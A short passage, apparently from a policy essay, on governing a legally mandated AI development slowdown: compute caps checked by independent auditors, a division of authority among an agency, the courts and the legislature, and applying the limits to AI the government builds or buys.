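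Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still trust the government more than the companies to make them. Rules that require less judgement would leave less room for abuse. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, independent auditors would verify how each company divides its computing power, so competitors and the public could see whether it was keeping to a cap. They admit it is hard to define exactly which work makes AI more capable.

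Dividing power over a slowdown would also help. An independent body could measure progress, an agency could rule on individual models, courts could hear appeals, and only the legislature could extend the slowdown. The limits should also apply to AI that the government builds or buys for itself. Otherwise ministers and generals could come out of a slowdown with much better AI than the courts, journalists and citizens who are supposed to hold them to account.
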